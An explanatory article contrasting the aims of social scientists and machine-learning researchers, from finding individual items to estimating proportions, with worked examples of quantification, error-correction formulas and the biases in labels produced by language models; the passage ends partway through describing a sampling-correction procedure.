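# The different goals of social scientists and machine-learning researchers, and how they affect joint research

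## What are the two goals?

Machine-learning researchers build programs that learn a task from examples. Social scientists, such as sociologists and political scientists, study how people behave and how societies work. Because the internet has put so much of social life into digital form, the two groups now study much of the same material, often together. They can have different goals even when they share a dataset or a program.

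A congressional office, for example, has to act on every letter it receives, so it wants each one sent to the staff member who handles that subject. A political scientist studying the same mail wants to know what share of it concerns each policy area, and does not need the individual letters after counting them. Sending a letter to the wrong desk is a failure for the office, however accurate the rest of the sorting is. The same mistake need not distort the political scientist's estimates, as long as mistakes in one direction roughly cancel mistakes in the other.

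In *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, the political scientists Hopkins and King (2010) described this difference with a metaphor that people in both fields still repeat. Computer scientists, they wrote, "may be interested in finding the needle in the haystack", for example when a search engine has to return the right web page, while social scientists "are more commonly interested in characterizing the haystack."

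The office needs a list of labeled items so that somebody can forward, answer or delete each one. "Finding rare cases" is a convenient name for this goal, though the wanted items need not be rare. The name fits best when they are, as when a security team looks for the one threatening message in a million. The political scientist's goal, describing a population, calls for a statement about the letters as a whole. This might be a proportion, such as "a sixth of this year's letters were about health care", a trend, or a comparison between groups.

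Hopkins and King's image reflected a practical complaint. Computer scientists had built most of the available tools to classify individual documents, and a tool that classifies a high percentage of documents correctly can still get the proportions badly wrong. Hopkins and King's method estimates the proportions directly. They tried it on, among other things, the opinions that thousands of people expressed each day about the US presidency, and the work led to a company, Crimson Hexagon. King later described the difference in goals more bluntly in *Gary King on Big Data Analysis* (2017), an episode of the podcast Social Science Bites, saying, "We only care about what everybody's saying." King added that the mathematics resembled that of an earlier project on causes of death in poor countries. Setting health priorities depends much more on how many deaths each disease causes than on any one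 patient's diagnosis.

### "How is that even research?"

The best-known use of the quotation came eight years later, in the essay *Computational Social Science ≠ Computer Science + Social Data* (Wallach, 2018). Hanna Wallach trained in machine learning and then moved into computational social science, the study of social phenomena with digitised data and statistical or computational methods. In the essay, Wallach recalls overhearing computer scientists and social scientists ask of each other's work, "how is that even research?" Wallach could not see why until reading the lines about the needle and the haystack, and then concluded that the two groups were pursuing different kinds of goal and each was judging the other's work by its own.

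One of Wallach's examples is a study of whether faculty hiring in the United States follows a hierarchy that reflects social inequality. The researchers modelled the placements of thousands of tenure-track academics. A computer scientist who expects a paper to offer a more accurate technique may be puzzled to find none in this study. Nobody would use it to look up where a given person got a job. A social scientist may be just as puzzled by a paper on a more accurate classifier, because it makes no claim about society that could turn out to be true or false.

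Wallach's own fieldwork provides a good example of a haystack question. Wallach and a collaborator, Bruce Desmarais, used North Carolina's public records law to ask all 100 of the state's county governments for their managers' emails from a three-month period. As an experiment, they told some counties, chosen at random, that other counties had already complied. On average, these counties acknowledged the request in fewer days and were more likely to fulfil it. The result describes counties as a group. It doesn't show whether any particular county sent its emails because it had heard about the others, but the research question didn't require that.

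Wallach calls the two goals prediction and explanation. Hopkins and King drew a slightly different contrast, since the share of letters about health care explains nothing by itself. Wallach's essay is also one person's recollection, with no count of how often such conversations happen. César Hidalgo, who trained in physics and works on networks, also came to social questions from a technical field and gives a similar account. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of critical essays, quotes Hidalgo on why "social and natural scientists fail to see eye to eye". In Hidalgo's account, social scientists want to explain how particular social and economic mechanisms shape a network and how the network then affects people's lives. Two recollections cannot show how common the misunderstanding is, but both attribute it to a difference over what the work is for.

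### The basic terms in one small example

Suppose the congressional office wants to pick out the letters about health care but has too many to read. It can use a classifier, a program that assigns each item to a category. Staff first label a batch of old letters by hand. Most of these letters become the training data, the examples from which the program learns to recognize a health-care letter. Staff set aside the rest, called the holdout set, and use it only to test the finished program. They test it on letters it has not seen because a program nearly always does better on the examples it learned from.

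Suppose the holdout set contains 600 letters, 100 of which are actually about health care. The counts below come from *Quantification* (Moreo and Sebastiani, 2024), the slides for a summer-school course, where the 600 items are unspecified.

| | About health care | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the letter | 95 | 20 | 115 |
| Classifier leaves it unflagged | 5 | 480 | 485 |
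| Total | 100 | 500 | 600 |

The classifier puts 575 of the 600 letters in the right category, so its accuracy is 96%. That single figure hides several others:

- **Sensitivity**, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Here it is 95 out of 100, or 95%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged: 480 out of 500, or 96%.
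- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 95 out of 115, or about 83%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of the whole set that belongs to the category: 100 out of 600, or 16.7%. It is a fact about the letters and would be the same if nobody had built a classifier.

Precision surprises people most often, because it depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. Suppose the same program sorts 6,000 letters, of which only 100 are about health care. With sensitivity still at 95%, it finds 95 of them. With specificity still at 96%, it also flags 4% of the other 5,900, which is 236 letters. Staff now open 331 letters, and fewer than three in ten are about health care, although the program has not changed. Even this result is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mail changes. Moreo and Sebastiani point out that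 this is usual for a medical screening test but not for a classifier.

The population is the whole set that a researcher wants to make a statement about, and researchers can easily be vague about it. In the political scientist's example, it might be these 600 letters, or all the letters that the office receives this year. It might also be the opinions of everybody in the district, including people who never write to Congress, in which case most of the work would remain even after a perfect count of the letters. The quantity of interest is the exact number or relationship that a study aims to estimate. Here it could be the prevalence of health-care letters in a given month, or the change in that prevalence after a vote.

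People with the two goals use the same table differently. An office worried about missing a letter looks at sensitivity, and one whose staff are short of time looks at precision. The political scientist wants to know how close the study comes to 16.7%.

### How far the contrast holds

Hopkins and King write that computer scientists "may be" interested in needles, while social scientists are "more commonly" interested in the haystack. These hedges matter because the goals are tendencies within each field and do not define either one.

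Ethnographers, who study a group or place by spending long periods in it, are the clearest exception among social scientists, because many of them deliberately look for unusual cases. In *How many cases do I need?*, Small (2009) imagines a graduate student who plans to study one neighbourhood in depth to learn how neighbourhood poverty affects births outside marriage. The student picks a typical-looking neighbourhood so that the findings will generalise. Small argues that this doesn't help, because one neighbourhood is a sample of one however typical it looks. Similarly, interviewing a single average American for 200 more hours would not reveal what Americans think. The student might do better in a neighbourhood where the mayor had tried something unique, such as higher rent subsidies and money towards college for mothers who marry before their second child. There the student could watch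 poverty, policy and family decisions affect one another in ways that an average neighbourhood might never show.

Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, makes the same argument with a medical example. A clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers who use them. It chose a workplace that had followed every safety rule instead of sampling workplaces at random, reasoning that if damage turned up there, it would probably turn up in less careful workplaces too.

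These researchers also want a needle, but while the congressional office needs as many letters on a subject as it can get, a case-study researcher may need only one case. It can be an unusual one, picked for what it can reveal about how something works in general. It cannot show what proportion of cases are like it, and Small is firm that nobody should use it to estimate one. Other social scientists do not always accept this approach. When Small published a book about a mostly Puerto Rican housing complex in Boston, a demographer who reviewed it asked whether the findings applied to other neighbourhoods, which is close to the question Wallach overheard.

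Some computer scientists are also exceptions, because they want to know how many items belong to a category, not which ones. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, written at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, proposed methods for estimating this number. One proposed use was to track the number of news articles about terrorism each month. Forman called the task quantification, which is now the name of a small research field. Moreo and Sebastiani, who are also computer scientists, tell their students that they care about the haystack and not the needle. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the plan for a shared exercise in which teams test quantification methods, gives the example that most people who sort tweets into positive and negative care only about how many there are of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a recent survey, has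 a section on text quantification, which it defines as estimating the distribution of categories over a whole collection.

The old contrast probably remains, judging by what Moreo and Sebastiani report about their field. They note that machine-learning researchers often treat quantification as only a step towards a better classifier, and that few of its potential users have heard of it. They add that most social scientists who need proportions still classify every text and count the results, mainly because they do not know that alternatives exist. Moreo and Sebastiani have an interest in promoting quantification and give no figures for this. If they are right, though, many social scientists are estimating proportions with tools designed to classify individual texts, even though computer scientists have built better ones.

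The two goals can also appear in the same project. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, studied 16,828 Reddit users after the "Great Ban" of 2020, when the site removed many communities at once. They wanted to know which of 753 characteristics, from writing style to past activity, help to predict how users react. They judged their models by how well they estimated the share of users who became more or less active, toxic, or varied in the communities they joined. Changes in activity and toxicity were easier to estimate than changes in variety. The researchers chose this group-level approach because, they argue, moderators need to understand broad trends more than they need a precise prediction for each person. Yet they say the work is meant to help platforms fit their interventions to individual users, which would require platforms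 to assess each user separately.

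## How did the two fields come to want different things?

Governments needed totals long before computers could sort individual records. The US Constitution requires a census every ten years because a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives depends on its population. Census takers try to reach every household, but Congress needs only each state's total to divide the seats.

Counting a whole population is expensive, and in the first half of the twentieth century statisticians worked out how to describe one from a small sample. If everybody has a known chance of selection, a researcher can calculate how far the sample's result is likely to be from the true figure. How the researcher picks the sample can matter much more than its size. In 1936 the magazine Literary Digest collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt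 in the presidential election, but Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The people who sent back ballots differed from voters in general, so collecting more ballots in the same way would not have helped.

Social scientists applied the same habits to texts. In content analysis, coders read documents, sort them into categories using written rules, and report the totals. During the Second World War, the political scientist Harold Lasswell led a project at the Library of Congress that treated each editorial only as one unit in a count of political symbols, such as the names of countries and leaders, in the world's press.

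Many social scientists also want to know why the totals come out as they do. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalls a typical study of whether a university discriminated against women in its salaries. A statistician used personnel files to record each faculty member's salary, gender and 25 measures of academic performance, such as papers published. The statistician then used a regression to estimate how much salary differed by gender among people who were otherwise alike, rather than to work out what a given professor should earn.

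### Sponsors who wanted working systems

People who pay for speech recognition want a machine that transcribes what one speaker has just said. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, thought they were getting very little for their money in the 1960s. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of one of the field's leading figures, describes how Pierce brought most speech recognition research in the United States to a halt. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, in a letter to an acoustics journal, he wrote that most people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything from the failures. He wanted engineers to wait until scientists understood language better.

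Frederick Jelinek went to IBM in 1972 to work on speech recognition. His group compared rival programs on the same training and test material and scored them automatically, by a rule fixed in advance. A sponsor could then see whether this year's program made fewer mistakes than last year's, even if nobody fully understood why. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech-recognition programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and extended the idea to competing research groups. Every group worked on the same data and faced the same automatic scoring, an approach called the common task method.

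At first, according to Liberman, DARPA mainly wanted to convince sceptics that it was not paying for another round of what Pierce had called glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the constant tests were like being back in kindergarten. The method survived because newcomers could join easily and it gave funders proof of gradual progress during decades when the technology had no great commercial success. Small gains eventually added up to speech recognition that people could use. Liberman was writing a tribute, so he may give Jelinek's approach more credit than a neutral history would, but his account explains well why a sponsor would like a score.

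*The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) prints sentences from Resource Management, one of the shared speech tasks. They are questions a naval officer might ask a database, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" The officer wants a count, but the speech researchers had to get the words of that particular question right. Mishearing "Galveston" counted as an error, even if the opposite mistake occurred in another sentence.

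Shared tasks need shared data, which were hard to get. The Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 to solve this problem (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*). DARPA meanwhile extended the method to text retrieval, the technology behind search engines, and to translation and summarization. Commercial buyers had much the same needs as the military. An email provider has to decide whether to deliver each message, so a spam filter that estimated the share of spam perfectly but blocked the wrong messages would be useless.

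The common task method can be used for estimating proportions as well as for finding individual items. The LeQua exercise, for example, scores teams on how well they estimate proportions. But the method requires an answer key, and social scientists often ask questions for which nobody has one, such as how neighbourhood poverty affects births outside marriage.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman, who recalled the salary study, had worked for clients of the second kind. He gave up a post as an academic probability theorist and spent thirteen years as a freelance consultant, mostly on prediction problems such as telling a ship's class from radar signals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted 12 hours' warning of dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles. Breiman built a predictor from five years of readings on more than 450 weather variables and tested it on the next two years'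 readings. It raised too many false alarms, and he regarded the project as a failure. For another EPA project, he had to detect chlorine in chemical compounds. He used a decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of yes-no questions, and it was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

When Breiman described the method to a prominent academic statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Statisticians usually used "model" to mean a formula that they assumed had produced the data, apart from some random noise. In the 2001 paper, Breiman called this approach the data modelling culture and estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to it. The other 2%, along with many people in other fields, belonged to the algorithmic modelling culture, which treated the process behind the data as unknown and judged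 a program by how well it predicted cases that weren't used to build it.

Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a model are about the model, and are wrong about the world if the model is a poor copy of it. Statisticians tested how well their models fit the data, but the tests were weak. In a simulation with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Several models could also pass the same tests and give different explanations of the data. In the salary study, people accepted the result as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether the data could answer the question. Breiman proposed checking how accurately a model predicts new cases, and trusting its account of the world only as far as that accuracy justified.

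Cox, a British statistician who replied in the same issue, preferred to start from a question rather than from data, and noted that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. One example was how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. A program may predict cancers well under today's practice, but its data include no cases from a world with fewer X-rays. Breiman agreed, and accepted that a model built on scientific knowledge was reasonable when data were short. They disagreed about how common such problems were. Cox's examples of problems better suited to pure prediction were short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting, which Breiman thought were among the least interesting problems of that kind.

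Bradley Efron, another statistician, objected in a second reply that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office just needs a program that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. Efron also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to choose flattering examples or to spend more effort on the new method. Lenders, like the post office, need an answer about each case, and Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac largely sided with Breiman, whose conclusions matched what Hoadley had seen in business.

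The argument has continued, and both sides have shifted somewhat. Nearly twenty years later, Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, called prediction algorithms powerful additions to statistics that still needed substantial development before scientists could use them routinely. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, took up Cox's point about changed conditions. Testing a program on held-back data assumes that the new cases that matter will resemble those data. Kass finds this assumption reasonable in many business and policy settings but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones, where researchers trust a result because it holds up across different experiments. This seems the most durable objection, because collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

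Breiman's cultures do not exactly match the needle and the haystack. Kass's favourite example of careful data modelling is a search for needles. In that 1964 study, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written each of 12 disputed Federalist Papers. Breiman emphasised prediction but also worked on a haystack question, the accuracy of proposed adjustments to the 1990 US census. Breiman read thousands of pages of evaluation documents and concluded that the adjustments came largely from bad data.

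### Computational social science since 1990

As social life moved online, more social scientists began to use computer scientists' tools. Bao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *From Division to Unity*, traced this change through 11 million English-language papers published between 1990 and 2021 in sociology, economics, political science and psychology. They trained a classifier to recognise computational social science, using 2,500 papers from specialist journals and conferences as positive examples. For negative examples, they chose abstracts that contained none of the 500 words closest in use to "computational" and checked them by hand. On papers held back from training, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.6% of the negative examples and missed about 1% of the positive ones.

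The flagged share has recently been highest in sociology, at about 8–9%, but this is probably too high. In testing, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.6% of ordinary papers, and at that rate it would flag 3.6% of papers even in a field with no computational social science. If the test error rates hold for sociology, the true share is nearer 5%. It could be lower still, because the negative examples were unusually easy to recognise, so the classifier may wrongly flag more papers in practice. Bao and colleagues ask readers to consider the error rates but do not correct for them. The trend is more reliable than the level, provided the error rates stayed roughly constant.

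Growth in the number of papers began in psychology between 2000 and 2005. Sociologists' interest fell in those years, and Bao and colleagues suggest this was probably because sociologists distrusted computer simulations that nobody had checked against real data. Sociology and political science joined in after about 2005, when large records of online behaviour became available. Economics came late, with a sharp rise after about 2014. Bao and colleagues think economists were slow to accept mostly descriptive work because they care a great deal about causes, and that the predictive power of machine learning then drew them in. The dates come from paper counts, but the reasons are the researchers' interpretation.

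Bao and colleagues tested whether computational papers differed from the rest by using a language model to place each abstract in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. In the 1990s computational papers were scattered among the others. From the early 2000s until 2014 they formed a separate cluster, which was most distinct in sociology. Then the cluster loosened and computational papers moved back towards the others, except in economics.

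People with different aims can write similar abstracts, so the similarity may not mean that the two fields' goals have merged. One sign that the older aims survived in political science is that the vocabulary of politics moved much closer to the vocabulary of cause and effect between 1990 and 2021, while computational methods were spreading through the field. The study also left out computer science papers, so it cannot show whether computer scientists moved towards social scientists' questions.

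### Who cites whom

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced citations in AI papers from 1950 onwards in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*. They found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In a separate summary, Frank adds that industrial laboratories have overtaken universities as the hubs of AI research, and that social scientists are less likely to cite AI papers from industry. Funders may therefore affect who reads the research as well as what it is for.

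Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, counted 3.1 million citations in about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Nearly 82% went to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.6% to psychology and 1.0% to sociology. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% by 2020. Their diversity index, the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, although most other fields saw no such decline.

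These numbers are good evidence of what language researchers read, or at least acknowledge, but weaker evidence of their goals. A paper can cite a sociologist in its introduction and then report only a classifier's accuracy. Forman's method for counting news articles could rest entirely on computer science and still answer a haystack question. Computer science has also grown enormously, so its share of citations might have risen even if researchers' interest in society had stayed the same. Radford and Joseph (2020), who work where the fields meet, give more direct evidence in *Theory In, Theory Out*. They write that core machine-learning researchers choose problems for technical innovation, while social scientists more often look for new insights about the social world.

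Researchers in other fields now borrow heavily from computer science. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that almost 75% of papers that use AI methods, across all disciplines, cite at least one computer science paper, compared with under 30% of other papers. Researchers usually cite the makers of the tools they use, so the difference reflects how far the tools have spread and is very little evidence of what people want from them.

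Computer scientists have also taken up social topics without social scientists. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used a classifier to find sentences about ethical or social concerns in about 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0% of these sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. Those mixed teams still gave more of each paper to such concerns, about 21% of the sentences examined against 8% for the computer scientists. However, the study uses a broad definition of social concerns. One of its examples is a sentence complaining that hate-speech classifiers are not robust enough for practical use, which is a technical problem with a social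 subject.

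## Why can an accurate classifier misdescribe a population?

A classifier can sort most documents correctly and still get the proportion in each category badly wrong, as Hopkins and King warned. The problem is easiest to see when the category is rare, as in a search for threats.

### Counting threats with a threat detector

Suppose a platform holds 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are threats. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 900 of the threats and 5% of the 99,000 harmless posts, or 4,950, for a total of 5,850 flagged posts.

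This tool would help a security team, which could read 5,850 posts instead of 100,000 and still see 900 of the 1,000 threats. In 5,850 posts picked at random, the team would see about 59. Only 15% of the flagged posts are threats, but a person can usually dismiss a false alarm quickly.

A researcher who used the share of flagged posts to estimate how common threats are would report 5.85%, nearly six times the true figure of 1%, even though the tool classifies 95% of the posts correctly. The estimate is too high because the tool raises 4,950 false alarms and misses only 100 threats. If those two numbers were equal, the errors would cancel out and the estimate would be exact, however many errors there were.

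A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of how common something is. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 posts are threats, a classifier that misses 500 threats and wrongly flags 500 harmless posts makes 1,000 mistakes, but it flags 1,000 posts, which is the correct total. A classifier that misses 900 threats and wrongly flags 50 harmless posts makes only 950 mistakes, but it flags 150 posts and so puts the share of threats at 0.15% instead of 1%.

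Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2023), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, give an extreme example from political science. The rule "war never occurs" is right more than 99% of the time about whether two countries are at war in a given year, but it is useless for studying war. They also point out that the share of your email that lands in the spam folder is a biased estimate of how much spam you get. Designers tune the filters to let doubtful messages through because people mind losing a real message more than seeing some spam.

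More categories leave more room for error. A program that sorts 60% of documents correctly into eight categories could still be wrong about a category's share by as much as 40 percentage points. Jerzak and colleagues note that search engines returned relevant results at about that 60% rate in 2019. A searcher might be quite satisfied with that, because trying another search term takes very little effort.

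### Correcting the count

If the researcher knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, some algebra can undo the damage. Every flagged post is either a threat or not, so the flagged share is the sum of two parts (statisticians call this the law of total probability):

> flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this equation gives the true share:

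> true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the threat posts, the numerator is 0.0585 − 0.05 = 0.0085, and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. Their ratio is 0.01, the correct 1%. Epidemiologists use the same kind of correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In practice the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a holdout set of posts that people have labelled by hand. If the estimate of specificity is 94% instead of 95%, the numerator becomes 0.0585 − 0.06 and the corrected share of threats is −0.18%. If the estimate is 96%, the corrected share is 2.2%. Errors of this size are common. With 500 harmless posts in the holdout set, the estimate of specificity will typically be off by about one percentage point.

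The formula works much better for common categories. If 40% of the posts were threats, the tool would flag 39% of all posts, and the same mistake about specificity would change the corrected share only from 40% to 39.3%. When threats are rare, the correction is hardly worth making. To estimate their share to within 0.2 percentage points, the researcher would need to check more than 60,000 harmless posts, even if sensitivity were already known. Reading about 9,500 randomly chosen posts without a classifier would be as precise.

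The correction also fails if the error rates change, for example because people start to joke or argue in new ways. The researcher can't tell this from the flagged share, which could rise because of more threats or more false alarms.

### Estimating shares without sorting documents

Hopkins and King extended the correction to many categories. Suppose a political scientist sorts letters into ten subjects. For each true subject, such as health care, the hand-labelled letters show how often the classifier assigns a letter to health care, to taxes, and to each of the other subjects. The share of all letters that the classifier assigns to a subject is the sum of ten parts, one from each true subject. This gives ten equations, which the researcher solves together to find the ten true shares.

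They then dropped the classifier. The equations need only a feature that the researcher can check for in every document and that is more common in some categories than in others. A classifier's decision can be that feature, but so can the presence of a word. Suppose that 60% of the labelled posts in favour of a president contain the word "proud", and only 10% of the posts against. In a new batch of posts, 25% contain it. If p is the share of the new posts in favour, then 0.25 = 0.60p + 0.10(1 − p), so p is 30%. The researcher can calculate this share without knowing which individual posts are favourable.

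An estimate based on a single word would be unreliable, so the real method uses about 16 word stems at a time (the stem of "voting" and "voted" is "vot"). Each stem is either present in a document or absent, so 16 stems allow 65,536 patterns. The program calculates how common each pattern is within each category of the labelled documents, then finds the mixture of categories that comes closest to producing the patterns in the new documents. It repeats this with many random sets of stems and averages the results.

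The key assumption is that people in a given category write in the same way, on average, in the labelled and the new documents. The share of documents in each category can differ a great deal between the two sets. This matters because a classifier normally needs both sets to come from the same population, and researchers often cannot arrange that. For example, they may label one batch of posts about a candidate and then want an estimate for every later day of the campaign, when opinion may have changed.

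The words people use can also change. If the president's supporters start using the word "proud" less, so that only 40% of their posts contain it, a batch with 30% support will contain the word in 19% of posts, and the method will estimate support at 18%. Jerzak and colleagues give the example of "Russian election hacking", a phrase that meant nothing to most people a few years before the 2016 US election. The method also struggles when people in different categories use similar words. If 12% of favourable posts and 10% of unfavourable ones contained "proud", a small error in either figure would greatly change the estimate. Both problems get worse when the share of documents in each category differs greatly between the labelled documents and the new ones.

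Their improved method addresses these problems in two ways. First, it replaces the yes-or-no record of word stems with numerical measures of each text, which the program chooses to differ as much as possible between categories and overlap as little as possible with one another. Second, it uses matching, a technique from research on causes that compares like with like, to make the labelled documents more similar to the new ones before the program estimates each category's share. This reduces the errors caused by language coming into use or dying out.

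Jerzak and colleagues tested their method on 73 collections of text, from which they created 19,710 test sets with different mixtures of categories. It usually did better than the alternatives, including the 2010 version. They were evaluating their own method, and they warn that it will not do best on every data set, but few methods in this area have been tested so broadly.

If the labelled documents are a random sample of the whole set, the 2010 method estimates the share in each category roughly correctly even when the words don't help tell the categories apart, because the shares in a random sample are already a good estimate.

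### Labels from language models

Many researchers now label texts by describing the categories in a prompt to a large language model, which costs far less than using human coders. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested this practice or gave advice on it. Of the 85 that recommended it for at least some tasks, 48 did not discuss how to check the labels.

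Labels from language models can also give the wrong share for each category. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen, on six sets of human-labelled tweets, looking for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give whatever answer sounds more acceptable. By the human labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets in a set about abortion opposed it. The share was 27.9% by Zephyr's labels and 43.9% by each of the other two models' labels, mostly because the models assigned too many tweets to the category for no clear stance. Kotte tried four kinds of prompt, including one that told the model to act as a simple labelling function, and the closest estimate from any of them was 53.9%.

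In the hate speech data, 43% of the tweets were hateful. Mistral's estimate was 75.2% and Qwen's was 70.6%, because they labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as hateful. Zephyr's estimate was exactly 43.0%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. These errors happened to cancel at that share of hateful tweets. With the same error rates on a set where only 10% of tweets were hateful, Zephyr's estimate would be 28%, so it would miss more than half of a real fall in hate speech from 43% to 10%.

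These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and each test used fewer than 900 tweets, so the sizes of the errors are a poor guide to how a leading model would perform. But the Zephyr result doesn't depend on the model's quality, because any labeller can get a total right by luck, and checking only the total won't reveal that.

### From shares to relationships

Social scientists usually want to know whether something is more common in one group than in another, and they often put the labels into a regression to find out. Errors distort these comparisons even when the classifier has the same error rates for every group. Suppose that 2% of posts addressed to senators are threats, and 1% of those addressed to athletes. The threat detector from the first example would flag 6.7% of the first group and 5.85% of the second. Threats would look only about 15% more common in posts to senators, when they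 are actually twice as common.

The problem is worse if the errors differ between the groups. Suppose that 1% of posts in both groups are threats, but sports fans often talk about destroying the other team, so specificity is only 93% for posts addressed to athletes. The tool would flag 7.8% of those posts and 5.85% of posts addressed to senators. The researcher would find that athletes receive a third more threats, even though the true rates are the same.

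Yang and Wang (2026) state in *Benchmark Illusion* that a regression on predicted labels gives the right answer on average only if the errors average out to zero for every combination of the variables in the study. They simulate 10,000 patient records in which an automatic annotator must find notes of a bad reaction to an antibiotic. The new drug's true effect is a regression coefficient of 1.0, which means it multiplies the odds of a bad reaction by about 2.7.

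| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the wrong label 15% of the time, at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of reactions among patients on the new drug and 1% among the rest | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of reactions among patients on the new drug and 30% among the rest | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In Yang and Wang's simulation, the least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. Annotators 2 and 3 have almost the same accuracy, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose these error patterns, so the simulation shows only that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of the drug's safety.

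Yang and Wang then looked for the problem in real studies. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States, human graders' scores of the children's essays showed an effect of 0.44 on social studies writing. They had eight language models score the same essays. All eight models' scores showed a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores agreed most closely with the graders' did not give the closest estimate of the effect. A study using any of the models could have concluded that the programme worked, but would have underestimated its effect.

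The second study originally found that Russian state television was more likely to credit officials with good economic news than to blame them for bad news. Some of the language models reproduced this finding, while others gave the opposite result, even though the data and the analysis were the same each time.

### How often do language-model labels mislead?

Baumann and colleagues provide the largest test so far. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a tweet frames content moderation as a problem, and had 18 models do them with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They also drew up 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and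 one for each combination of model and prompt, using the labels it produced, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

The conclusion here is whether a difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Labels from GPT-4o, which did best, produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels did not. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for these two situations to get an overall rate of 31%. The smallest models were wrong about half the time.

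High accuracy did little to prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The wording of the prompt had almost no effect on the average risk of a wrong conclusion. Agreement among human coders didn't predict the risk either, so a model isn't necessarily safe to use even on easy tasks.

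An unscrupulous researcher could easily get a significant result by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. The figure was still about 70% when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a restriction that would probably reassure a reviewer. The paper's title refers to this practice with a play on "p-hacking", which means trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant.

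The 31% measures disagreement with the human labels, so a result that narrowly passes the significance threshold with one set of labels and narrowly fails with the other counts as an error. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained frequent far from it. More than half of the hypotheses compared texts that contain a certain keyword with texts that don't, and researchers would not publish many of these comparisons. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Larger models did better in the study, though the gains shrank as the models grew. A researcher using a leading model today can probably expect a lower error rate, but cannot assume that it is close to zero.

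### Using a random sample of human labels

If a model's errors were known, a researcher could subtract them. Two recent methods share a basic procedure for doing this, in which experts label a random sample of the texts.

1. The model labels every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample in which every text has a known chance of selection, and experts label the sample.
3. For each text in the sample, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the expert's and divides the result by the chance of selection.
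4. The researcher adds this correction to the model's label. Texts outside the sample keep the model's label. The new values then replace the labels in whatever the study needs, such as an average or a regression.

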